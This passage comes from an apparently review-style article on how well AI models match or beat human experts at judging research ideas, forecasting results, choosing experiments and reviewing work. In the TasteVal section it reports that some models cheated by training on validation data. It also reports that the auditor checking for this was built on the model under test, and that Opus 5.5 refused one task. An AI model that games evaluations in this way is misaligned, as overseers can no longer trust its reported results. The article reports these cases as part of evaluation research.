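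Ten people also answered some of the questions and chose the authors' direction 61% of the time. They saw each pair in only one order, so Trehan and Chopra do not compare them with the models. Scoring each of the models' answers separately allows a rough comparison and gives 76% for Gemini 3 Pro, the model that agreed with authors most, but the people answered only 23 of the 80 questions. Both did worse than a simple rule that involves no scientific judgement. Always picking the option whose text is most similar to the project description gives the authors' choice in 80% of pairs.

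### Why AI ideas resemble one another

When models disagreed with the authors, they often disagreed in the same way. In 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four of the eight models settled on the alternative. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They identified four to eight earlier works behind each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, then asked nine models to propose a new idea from the titles and abstracts of those works. A language model then sorted all the ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of contribution they made.

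Connecting separate lines of work was the motivation for 12.1% of the human ideas and for 47.1% to 64.2% of the AI ideas, depending on the model. Combining existing methods was the main contribution in 5.1% of human ideas and 22.5% to 38.7% of AI ideas. The human papers were spread more evenly over other kinds of work, such as explaining a result, building a measuring tool or finding where a method fails. In all three model families that Chen and colleagues tested in two sizes, the larger model gave a narrower range of motivations than the smaller one.

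The set-up probably exaggerates the difference. The models were told to look for gaps across the papers they were given, which encourages ideas that connect those papers. The human authors had also run experiments before writing up their motivation, and an unexpected result can turn a plan to combine two methods into a paper on why one of them fails. Still, the 2024 study also suggests that models propose a narrow range of ideas, since only 200 of the 4,000 it generated were distinct, even though the model was told not to repeat itself.

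The narrowness of AI ideas is easy to miss when looking at one idea at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than the human papers on how precisely its ideas identified an obstacle. A laboratory that needs one good project may therefore see nothing wrong with its AI's suggestions, but a field that relies on the same few models could end up with thousands of versions of the same project. A researcher whose ideas differ from the AI's then adds value even if those ideas are no better.

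### Extending frameworks and replacing them

The sameness of AI proposals is the best evidence for the broader claim that AI can extend an existing scientific framework but cannot replace it. A model learns from the existing literature and starts each proposal from a selection of it, so it seems likely to recombine existing ideas. The agents in *IdeaTaste* rarely proposed theoretical work or argued that a field should ask different questions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite proposed a new method at least 99% of the time, whatever the field or set-up. Evans likewise found that no model proposed a null hypothesis unprompted.

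The usual reply is that most progress does not replace frameworks either, which is what Favaro and Clark argue about AI research. *IdeaTaste* offers some support for this from one model in one field. In automated research, 3.4% of the 2026 human papers had an approach that matched an earlier paper's, compared with at most 0.5% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's proposals. By this measure the human papers stayed closer to existing work than the AI proposals did, partly because research groups were continuing their own projects. (Being further from earlier work does not make a proposal more original in any useful sense, since a bad idea can also be unlike anything before it.)

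The reply is convincing for most research jobs. Few of the people in these comparisons have replaced a framework, so an inability to do so would not put AI behind them. If AI does lack this ability, the scientists who keep an advantage are a small number whose most important ideas may come once in a career, and who are hard to identify in advance.

The claim remains untested, because none of these studies could have detected an AI proposal that overturned a framework. Such a proposal would not have matched the papers published over the following eight months, and reviewers trained in the old framework might well have marked it down.

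## Predicting which ideas and experiments will succeed

Forecasting whether an idea will work in an experiment is the cleanest test of scientific judgement, because people and models can make the same forecast and the result does not depend on anyone's opinion. Somebody still has to choose what counts as success, and some judgements, such as whether a finished paper deserves publication, have no outcome to check against.

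### Which of two ideas works better

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) compared how well people and AI predict which of two research ideas will do better. They collected pairs of ideas that had been tested against each other in the same paper at a leading AI conference, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into breaking its rules. Each pair had results on at least three benchmarks, and the idea that did better on most of them counted as the winner. Students checked the pairs against the original papers, which left 1,585 for testing. Another 6,000 older pairs were used for training.

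Their system combined an agent that searched for related papers with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that they had trained further on the 6,000 pairs. It picked the better idea in 77% of the test pairs. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, and other leading models of the time did about as well.

The untrained models' score of 51.9% may reflect some skill, although Wen and colleagues describe them as no better than guessing. As in Trehan and Chopra's test, a model had to pick the correct idea whichever order the two were shown in, so random guessing would score 25%.

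For the human baseline, 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics, judged 45 of the pairs. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), while the system was right for 29 (64.4%).

The experts showed almost no skill at this task. Each agreed with the group's majority about 75% of the time, but five people tossing coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time. Counting only the best expert in each topic raises the human score to 60%, but Wen and colleagues picked those experts by their scores on these same pairs. The best of five coin-tossers, picked the same way, would average about 69%. Researchers may well do better on their own projects, which they think about for longer than the nine minutes in this test. With only 45 pairs, the system's lead of seven could also be due to chance.

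Wen and colleagues then checked whether the system relied on superficial cues. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not lead it to favour them. They also had a language model suggest 289 possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more mathematical idea. On average, the system was right 81.3% of the time on pairs where a shortcut would have given the right answer and 68.5% of the time on pairs where it would not. For 34 of the shortcuts, including a preference for complicated or specialised ideas, accuracy on pairs where the shortcut failed was only about 61%. These shortcuts therefore explain part of the system's score, but no single shortcut explains most of it.

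For ideas of this size, published papers already contain thousands of wins and losses, and training on those outcomes alone provided enough feedback to learn from. This bears on Drago's argument that AI lacks the feedback to learn taste. GPT-4.1 scored 48% when it was trained on its own written reasoning as well as the outcomes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to the same task, rewarding a model for whatever reasoning leads to a correct forecast.

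### Leakage

A model can pass a forecasting test without forecasting anything if its training data included the result, a problem called leakage. This can happen with people too, and Wen and colleagues threw out three of the experts' 225 answers because the expert had already read about both ideas. But a model may have trained on most of the published literature, and asking it what it has read is not a reliable check.

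Researchers usually try to keep a model from having seen the answers by testing it on work published after its training data ended. In every test pair, at least one idea appeared after GPT-4.1's cutoff of June 2024, and the search agent could retrieve only earlier papers. Wen and colleagues also ran a safer test on unpublished results. They took projects from *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, in which researchers carried out human and AI ideas, and asked the system whether each new idea had beaten an existing method. It was right in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). This sample is too small to rule out luck, and since many of those ideas barely improved on simpler methods, always choosing the existing method might have scored well too.

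Testing a model on papers published after its training cut-off works only until newer models train on those papers. The models of late 2026 have probably trained on the papers in Wen and colleagues' test, so a high score from them would be weak evidence that they can predict results. *Proof of Time* uses a design that others can repeat with later dates. It freezes the literature at a cut-off and scores a model's judgements against what happens afterwards, such as citations and awards.

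### Frontier models in October 2026

Another solution is to run new experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three models proposed 288 changes to working programs for eight small machine-learning tasks and then carried them out. Half were meant to improve the program's score, and half to look reasonable but lower it. Five models then predicted each new score from a description of the change and its code.

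Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the changes, GPT-6 Astra for 76% and Kimi K3, the weakest of the five, for 69%. About 43% of the changes improved the score, so always predicting a fall would have been right at most 57% of the time. Opus 5.5's predictions of how much the score would move had an R² of 0.49, meaning they accounted for about half of the variation in the results.

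Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. This is partly a statistical effect, because an unsure forecaster should predict less extreme values than the most extreme results. But their figures also imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of a given size, the actual change averaged about 80% of it, so its predictions were, if anything, too extreme.

The experiments were new, but the tasks came from old public competitions on the website Kaggle, so the models may have seen solutions in training. In one task, Opus 5.5 predicted that adding one column of data would improve the score by 2.96 standard deviations, and the actual improvement was 2.75. That accuracy could reflect good judgement or memory of a winning solution. Bansal and colleagues also had no human baseline, so their results show that frontier models can forecast the effects of small changes,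 but not whether they do it better than people.

A laboratory's own records may further improve predictions. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Bansal and colleagues, 2026) found that models predicted the effect of changes in language-model research better when they had records of past experiments.

### What a better forecast is worth

Suppose a laboratory has two ideas, exactly one of which works, and can afford to test only one. Over 100 such choices, a judge who guesses will pick the working idea 50 times on average. A judge with 77% accuracy will pick it 77 times on average, giving the laboratory 54% more successes for the same money.

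If the laboratory can try the other idea when the first one fails, it always succeeds eventually, and the judge only saves it time. On average it runs 1 + (1 − p) projects, where p is the judge's accuracy.

| Judge, with accuracy from Wen and colleagues | Successes in 100 choices, one project each | Average projects run if the laboratory can try both |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 1.50 |
| Majority of five experts | 49 | 1.51 |
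| Best expert in each topic | 60 | 1.40 |
| Trained system, same 45 pairs | 64 | 1.36 |
| Trained system, all 1,585 pairs | 77 | 1.23 |

The average project in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* took 103 hours. At that length, a judge with 77% accuracy saves about 28 hours per choice compared with guessing. The saving shrinks as agents make testing faster, but it is large if each test requires months of training a large model.

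Good forecasts matter more when there are many ideas to choose from. Bansal and colleagues use a simple statistical model to calculate that picking the idea a judge ranks highest achieves, on average, √R² of the gain from picking the best idea, with both gains measured relative to the average idea. Before anyone runs an experiment, that is √0.49, or 70%, for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3.

The example makes the judge's task easier in one respect, because one of the two ideas always works. A judge who only compares ideas cannot warn the laboratory that both will fail.

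### Neuroscience and the other natural sciences

AI beat experts at a forecasting test in neuroscience before it did so in AI research. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a test called BrainBench from abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each question paired a real abstract with a copy whose results had been changed, for instance from a decrease to an increase. The 171 human experts chose the version they thought was real. For the models, Luo and colleagues counted the version to which the model assigned the higher probability as its choice. The models averaged 81.4% correct and the experts 63.4%. Experts who rated themselves in the top fifth for knowledge of a question's topic reached 66.2%.

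Luo and colleagues checked whether the BrainBench abstracts had leaked into the models' training data. They looked for text that a model predicted easily even though ordinary compression software could not shrink it much, which is a sign of memorisation. The Gettysburg Address showed this sign, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. The models also did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones, although the earlier papers were more likely to have appeared online beforehand.

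BrainBench is probably easier than real forecasting. Scientists write an abstract after they know the results, so its opening may hint at them. Wen and colleagues note that even a small model, Llama-2-7B, could score above 80% after extra training. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) found that models trained on text written backwards also did well. A model can therefore score highly without reading an abstract as a scientist would, although this does not make its predictions less accurate.

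People might still have had something to add, since people and models mostly found different questions hard (the correlation was only 0.15, against 0.75 between models). But *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, which combined human and model judgements on BrainBench, used a set of questions with a smaller performance gap between people and models, because combining their judgements may bring no improvement when the gap is large.

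*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, April 2026) is a harder test, with 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Of these, 40% were multiple choice, and the rest required a number or an explanation. Fifteen models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, scored between 14% and 26%, and experts working in their own subfields scored about 20%. Neither people nor models could forecast most of the results, and guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would give an overall score of roughly 10%. To keep the models from already knowing the results, Sehwag and colleagues used only papers published after March 2025 and switched off web search.

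The experts' one clear advantage was knowing when to trust their own forecasts. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they considered impossible to answer without an experiment and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time, however confident they were. But the models did better on questions the experts considered predictable, so a laboratory could have used the experts' judgement to decide which of the models' forecasts to act on, even though the experts were no more accurate overall. The models tested were from 2025 or earlier.

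BrainBench gave the opposite result, with models more accurate when they were more confident. One likely reason is that Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the model's internal probabilities, while Sehwag and colleagues prompted the model to rate its confidence from one to five. Internal probabilities may indicate a model's reliability better than its self-ratings do.

Bansal and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* paper in which Ashokkumar and three co-authors found that language models can predict the results of social science experiments but overestimate the size of the effects.

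### Citations as a stand-in for importance

An idea can work without being important. No experiment measures importance, so researchers often use the number of later papers that cite the work. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact, and measures that impact by citations.

They first trained a model to judge which of two papers had more citations. From 2.1 million papers they made 720,341 pairs, each from the same subfield and period, in which one paper had clearly more citations. The model read both titles and abstracts, wrote out its reasoning and picked one, and it was rewarded only if it picked the more-cited paper. Training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, a fairly small model, from 69.7% to 82.7% on test pairs, slightly above GPT-5.4 Thinking's 81.6%. The improvement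 was almost as large on papers published after Qwen3-30B's release (69.6% to 81.4%), so leakage from its original training data does not explain it. On biology papers, which were not in the data used to train the judge, accuracy rose only from 65.0% to 70.6%.

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model to generate ideas. For each paper, the generator proposed eight follow-up ideas, and the judge compared every pair. An idea's reward was the share of the other seven that it beat. After training, the generator's ideas won 81.5% of comparisons with those of its untrained version.

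Three other AI models judged those comparisons by predicting which idea would attract more citations. Nobody carried out the ideas. Given how the most exciting AI ideas fared in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, the generator may have learned to write proposals that merely sound important.

AI models did badly on a smaller test, *TastyBench*, which Parv Mahajan and two co-authors posted in December 2025. It ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 compared the papers' ideas in pairs. The resulting rankings bore little relation to the citation ranking, even though the papers dated from early 2024 and leakage should have helped the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.525, where 1 is a perfect match, when it could read each paper's introduction and methods, which often discuss the results.

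The two results are compatible because the tests differ greatly in difficulty. In Tong and colleagues' main test, one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, and the abstracts could include the results. Mahajan and his co-authors removed the results and used papers on one narrow topic, all with at least 20 citations. Their test is closer to choosing a project in advance. Neither team tested people, so the results don't show whether AI is better or worse than human researchers at these predictions.

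Citations also miss much of what makes a question worth pursuing. A widely cited paper can be wrong, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers attract little notice for years. Mahajan and colleagues suspect that citation speed partly reflects the authors' prestige and access to computing power. They also note that published papers are mostly successes, so the test cannot show whether a model recognises an idea that will fail. Prestige is not the whole explanation, since Tong and colleagues' training still helped by 8 to 12 percentage points when they matched papers by author or by topic. But their judge was also 86.3% accurate at predicting which of two papers got more attention online, so it may have learned partly what is popular.

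In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) scored models by whether later papers took up their ideas, a signal like the one in *IdeaTaste*, instead of by citations. The older and smaller Qwen2.5 outscored GPT-4.1. But it also made broader forecasts, which are easier to fulfil, and Li and colleagues could not determine how much of its lead came from that.

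## Deciding what to try next during an investigation

A researcher who picks a poor experiment can often recover, because the result informs the next choice. A model's skill at choosing what to try next is hard to test separately from its programming skill, because a model that codes well can succeed by trying more things without choosing them well.

### How TasteVal separates choosing from coding

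*TasteVal*, by Sherburn and Oliver Jaffe of P-Zero Research, splits the work between two roles. The Researcher, a person or a model, decides which experiments to run and interprets the results. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code and is not told whether a person or a model is directing it. The eight tasks come from AI research and include choosing training data, training language models and making a model resist hostile prompts.

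The tasks are secret so that no model can train on them, but Jaffe and Sherburn published one they did not use. The Researcher gets about five billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's average error on clean text, with every language counting equally. The raw text contains 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share means repeating the Zulu text more than four times. Much of the raw text is spam, menus and cookie notices. The Researcher has to decide how much repetition is useful, how strictly to filter, and which of these questions to test first.

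An attempt is a cycle of four steps:

1. The Researcher describes an experiment in words. A monitoring model rejects the description if it contains code or is so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions.
2. The Coder runs the experiment on a single H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, and reports what happened without interpreting it or suggesting what to do next.
3. The Researcher sees the score on a validation set, which is data for checking progress, but not the score on the test set, which determines the final result.
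4. The Researcher chooses the next experiment. The attempt ends when the chip has been busy for 40 hours or when 120 hours have passed, whichever comes first.

Thinking does not use up any of the 40 hours, and the Researcher can cancel an experiment that is going badly.

For the human baseline, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and paid each one to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field beforehand. The experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so the test compares AI with unaided people and does not measure how much people add when they work with AI.

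The baseline for each task was the best expert attempt, while each model's score was an average over six attempts. With 24 experts and eight tasks, the baseline was typically the best of three attempts, which would on average fall at about the 75th percentile of expert attempts. A model that matches the baseline is therefore probably better than the typical expert in the group.

### The compute multiplier

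The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is how many times less experimental computing a Researcher needs than the human baseline to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = chip hours the expert needs ÷ chip hours the model needs

Two attempts rarely end with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the weaker one's final score. In their example, the expert uses all 40 hours and finishes with a score that the model reached in 20, so the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the expert had passed the model's final score after ten hours, the multiplier would be 10/40 = 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the multipliers with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average to 1.

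The experiments run one after another, so a multiplier of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same hardware. It does not mean half the hardware would be enough, since a larger cluster allows more experiments at once but not more rounds of learning from results.

The calculation can exaggerate either side's lead, because it counts the weaker attempt's whole time budget even if its best result came earlier. If the expert in the example had reached their final score at hour 25, the multiplier would still be 2, although the expert took only 1.25 times as long as the model to get there.

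The multiplier also shows only how soon a model reaches the expert's final score, not how far it goes beyond it. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the result into human terms, using models they could compare with both Opus 5.0 and the experts. So Opus 5.5's multiplier is partly an estimate of how far Opus 5.0 is from the experts.

### Opus 5.5 and the experts

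Claude Opus 5.5 had a compute multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The last column below shows how much each model improved on a deliberately weak solution, regardless of speed, as a multiple of the best expert's improvement.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final improvement relative to the best expert |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
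| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.59 (0.31–1.09) | 0.92 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.45 (0.31–0.71) | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.12 (0.05–0.24) | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 finished only 14% ahead of the experts, even though its multiplier was 2.3. The later hours of an attempt usually bring little improvement, so a small difference in score can correspond to many hours of computing. GPT-5.6 Sol likewise achieved 92% of the experts' improvement with a multiplier of only 0.59.

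Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose multiplier has an interval entirely above 1. The intervals are wide mainly because there are only eight tasks, and a model's multiplier can differ by a factor of ten or more between tasks. Opus 5.5 also refused one task, though scoring everyone on the other seven gives almost the same result (2.25). Luck also usually raises the highest of several noisy scores a little. The evidence that several recent models match or beat the best expert attempts is stronger than the evidence for the exact size of any one model's lead.

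Some models tried to raise their scores by breaking the rules, most often by training on the validation data. An auditing agent looked for this and flagged none of the final submissions from the four leading models. But the auditor was itself based on Opus 5.5, and people confirmed only the cases it flagged, so they would not have caught any cheating it missed.

### What the experts cost

An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the chip and all the AI models involved. An expert's attempt cost $9,123, about 32 times as much. Most of that was salary, since the median expert worked for 67 hours and Sherburn and Jaffe value an expert's time at $119 an hour.

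At this scale, an expert could not repay their salary by saving computing power. The chip costs $2.50 an hour, so halving the 40-hour budget would save $50. If the same experiments needed 10,000 chips for 40 hours, halving the computing would save $500,000, and an expert who could do that would be well worth their salary. So human judgement may keep its value longest in the largest experiments, but *TasteVal* does not test those.

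AI can also improve its choices by reasoning for longer. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at the middle one and 1.29 at the highest. Jaffe and Sherburn then made it keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This made it about 1.38 times as efficient as before and cost 53% more, though the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes 1, which would mean no improvement. In these attempts it commonly predicted a numerical result before seeing it and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment, as a supervisor might teach a doctoral student to do.

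Jaffe and Sherburn directly tested how well models predict the scores of experiments. They gave models 1,173 experiments from earlier attempts, along with the scores that came before each one. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of assuming each score would equal the previous one and the highest accuracy that random variation in training allows. No people made these predictions, so there is no human baseline.

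### How people and models worked

The experts were better at deciding whether a result meant anything. Training the same model twice with different random starting values gives slightly different scores. In the strongest human attempts, the experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single-run improvement that was smaller. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment in this way, even though its multiplier was above 1.

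The human experts also worked in smaller steps. They proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, against 24 for Opus 5.5, and usually changed one thing at a time. Fable 5.1 tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment. It usually cancelled experiments only when something was broken, whereas the experts cancelled about five per attempt. The models that rarely gave up early on a failing idea still got better results for their computing time, although giving up early is often considered a sign of good taste.

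Older models' more basic problem was that they stopped having useful ideas. OpenAI's o1 typically found one working solution and then adjusted that solution's settings. GPT-5 improved its chosen solution after the first 30 hours in only 21% of its attempts, compared with 43% for Fable 5.1.

The division into Researcher and Coder may have held people back. The monitor rejected 5.6 experiments per human attempt and 0.5 per attempt by Opus 5.5. It rejected three quarters of the human experiments that failed its check because their descriptions were vague, and by the last ten hours of computing, the experts' rejection rate had fallen by 69%. Rejections used no computing time, so Jaffe and Sherburn do not consider them clear evidence that the setup put people at a disadvantage. But the experts were evidently still learning to give instructions in the required form. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs,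 its multiplier barely changed (0.80, against 0.84 with the roles divided). Nobody ran the same check on people, and some people may think better while writing their own code.

### Problems without a clean score

In *TasteVal* the problem is fixed and progress is easy to measure. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, scores vary little by chance, and each task runs on one chip. Sherburn and Jaffe acknowledge that these features may exaggerate how well the models would do in frontier AI research. The compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. They also try this rate in a forecasting model, but it describes progress on a narrow part of research judgement. They also note that the models might do better with improved tools or a budget closer to the experts'.

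Researchers often have to invent their own measure of success. To imitate this, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, the validation data and the scores in four tasks. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06, but with only four tasks, either fall could be due to chance. The human baseline still came from experts who could see their scores, so we can't conclude from the lower multipliers that people would have outperformed the models under equal conditions.

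Both models built their own tests in almost all of these attempts. Opus 5.0 often guessed what the hidden data looked like and found public datasets to match. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Choosing a good stand-in for what one cares about is a large part of scientific judgement. Opus 5.0 was better at this, though it was still less efficient than when it had the real score.

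Success on these tasks did not require a new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model sort 540 of the AI submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The best submissions mostly combined published methods, sometimes with a modification. The experts' submissions were similar, with 20% standard recipes, 72% combinations, 8% modifications and no inventions. People may be better than AI at finding new ideas when a problem demands one, but they had little reason to show it on these tasks.

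### Choosing the next step in real research

Sherburn and Jaffe wrote their own tasks, whereas Anthropic tested its models on decisions from its researchers' daily work. It examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before the investigation became productive again. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposal was better than the researcher's own next step.

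Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight to nine points. The comparison between the models is probably more reliable than these margins suggest, because both were tested on the same moments.

These percentages do not mean that Mythos Preview chose better than researchers in general, because they depend on which moments were selected. Suppose two equally good researchers each choose the right next step 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If someone collects only the moments when the first was wrong, the second will have been right in 70% of them and will look far better. The second could never look better in a collection of moments when the first was right.

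Anthropic states that its selection of moments rules out a like-for-like comparison. A footnote in its essay reports a check for whether the judge simply favoured Claude, using 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The models' proposals won only about 20% of the time in this check, which suggests that the judge did not favour Claude, at least not strongly. The low figure also shows how much the choice of moments affects the result.

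Combining the two figures gives a rough estimate of how often the model would win over a whole session. If a share q of a researcher's decisions were detours and the rest were strong, the model would win 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) of the time. It would win more than half the time only if more than about 68% of the decisions were detours. If one decision in ten were a detour, it would win 24% of the time. But real sessions also contain many ordinary decisions that fit neither group, and the 20% is for several models rather than Mythos Preview alone. A proposal that didn't win may also have been about as good as the researcher's choice. So the test cannot establish whether people or models are better at choosing the next step.

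No one carried out the models' proposals, so the judge had information about what went wrong with the researcher's choice but not about what would have gone wrong with the alternative. This gave the proposals an advantage. Untested AI ideas had the same advantage in the studies by Si and his co-authors, where their scores fell once researchers tried them. But the judge did have information about how the session got back on track, so it could identify a proposal that would have led there sooner.

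The test better supports using AI for a second opinion, since even a weaker judge can help if it is often right when the researcher is wrong. Mythos Preview seems to have suggested a better step in many of those cases. But the researcher benefits only by recognising when to take the advice. Following it every time, even when the researcher's own decision was strong, could do more harm than good.

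### Whole investigations with one number to improve

AI's results are most impressive when agents can run many experiments and measure each one against the same goal. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by having it speed up a program that trains a small AI model, and the faster program must still pass the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the original program was, so the factor of 52 would not carry over to real training.

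Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one was closer to open-ended research. The Claude agents closed 97% of the performance gap, against about 23% for two human researchers, where

share of the gap closed = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

If the weak supervisor alone were 60% accurate (the floor) and the strong model trained on correct answers were 80% accurate (the ceiling), closing 23% of the gap would give 64.6% accuracy, and closing 97% would give 79.4%.

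The difference is large, but the agents worked many more hours. The two people worked for about a week, or perhaps 80 hours between them, while the agents worked a combined 800 hours. The agents cost $18,000 in total, or about $22.50 per hour. We don't know how far the two researchers would have got with ten times as long. For a laboratory choosing between people and agents, however, the agents' ability to work in parallel and share their findings is an advantage, even if no single agent judged better than a person.

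The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, possibly because agents running many experiments against one score will find whatever raises it, including tricks that work only with the models and data in the experiment. An experienced researcher might have anticipated this and preferred a lower-scoring method that was more likely to generalise. The human researchers' method might also have failed to transfer, but the essay does not report testing it.

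Anthropic calls direction-setting the only meaningful role that humans played, but much of the agents' success depended on the scoring rubric that people wrote. Because the correct answers were already known, the agents could use the rubric to check their progress after every experiment. People supervising an AI on questions they could not answer themselves would have no known answers to score against, so someone would have to judge in another way whether the method was working.

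## Judging proposals, papers and finished results

Most research can't be checked against a known answer. Outside the parts of mathematics where a computer can check a proof, deciding whether a proposal or finished paper is any good usually means asking experts. Tests of AI judgement therefore mostly measure how often a model agrees with experts, which is little evidence of good judgement if the experts disagree with one another.

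### How consistent human reviewers are

NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice tested its reviewing by sending about a tenth of submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found that in 2021 the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%. On average, each committee rejected half of the papers the other accepted.

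The two committees agreed least about the best papers. They chose 29 and 25 for special presentation, and only three were on both lists. In a separate survey, even co-authors disagreed roughly a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better.

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to the first experiment, which they had run in 2014, to find out where the disagreement came from. They modelled each review score as a sum of three parts:

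score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of the paper

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share.

Cortes and Lawrence also counted the papers' citations seven years later. Higher review scores went with more citations among the rejected papers, but not among the accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, which makes any correlation harder to detect, and citations are a flawed measure of importance. Still, the result suggests that matching a typical reviewer is a low standard for AI.

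More agreement would not necessarily mean better judgement. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees that chose papers by counting each paper's references would be consistent without being correct.

### A test built from cases where experts agree

In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tried to find pairs of research proposals on which experts do agree, and then tested AI models on those pairs. The proposals were about AI safety, where success is often hard to measure. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 of them, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

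Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing a researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other discussion pair. Before discussion, these preferences agreed 53% of the time, hardly better than chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence. Both steps were needed to reach 68%, since agreement was 49% with discussion but no confidence filter, and 59% with the filter but no discussion.

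They then kept only pairs that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and allowed no proposal to appear in more than ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, on which they estimated human agreement at 77%. For many of these pairs, no other researcher had rated both proposals, so the estimate relies on comparing scores from different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had rated both, agreement was 83%.

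A calculation shows why the filtering was necessary. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently recognises it with probability q. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 53% implies that q is about 62%, so even a perfect judge would match a researcher's preferences only about 62% of the time. At 77% agreement, a perfect judge would match them about 87% of the time, which makes it much easier to tell good judges from bad ones.

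The filtering also removed the close calls, and deciding those is a large part of research judgement. One researcher supplied about 40% of the preferences that the models had to match, so the test partly measures agreement with that person.

The calculation assumes that one proposal really is better. Baig and colleagues sorted the disagreements by cause. Some involved mistakes, such as misreading the proposal (17%) or not knowing about earlier work (9%). In another 23%, the researchers made different predictions that an experiment might settle, for instance about how well a technique would generalise. But in 21%, the researchers gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, and no experiment could show whose weighting was right.

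### What the models' scores mean

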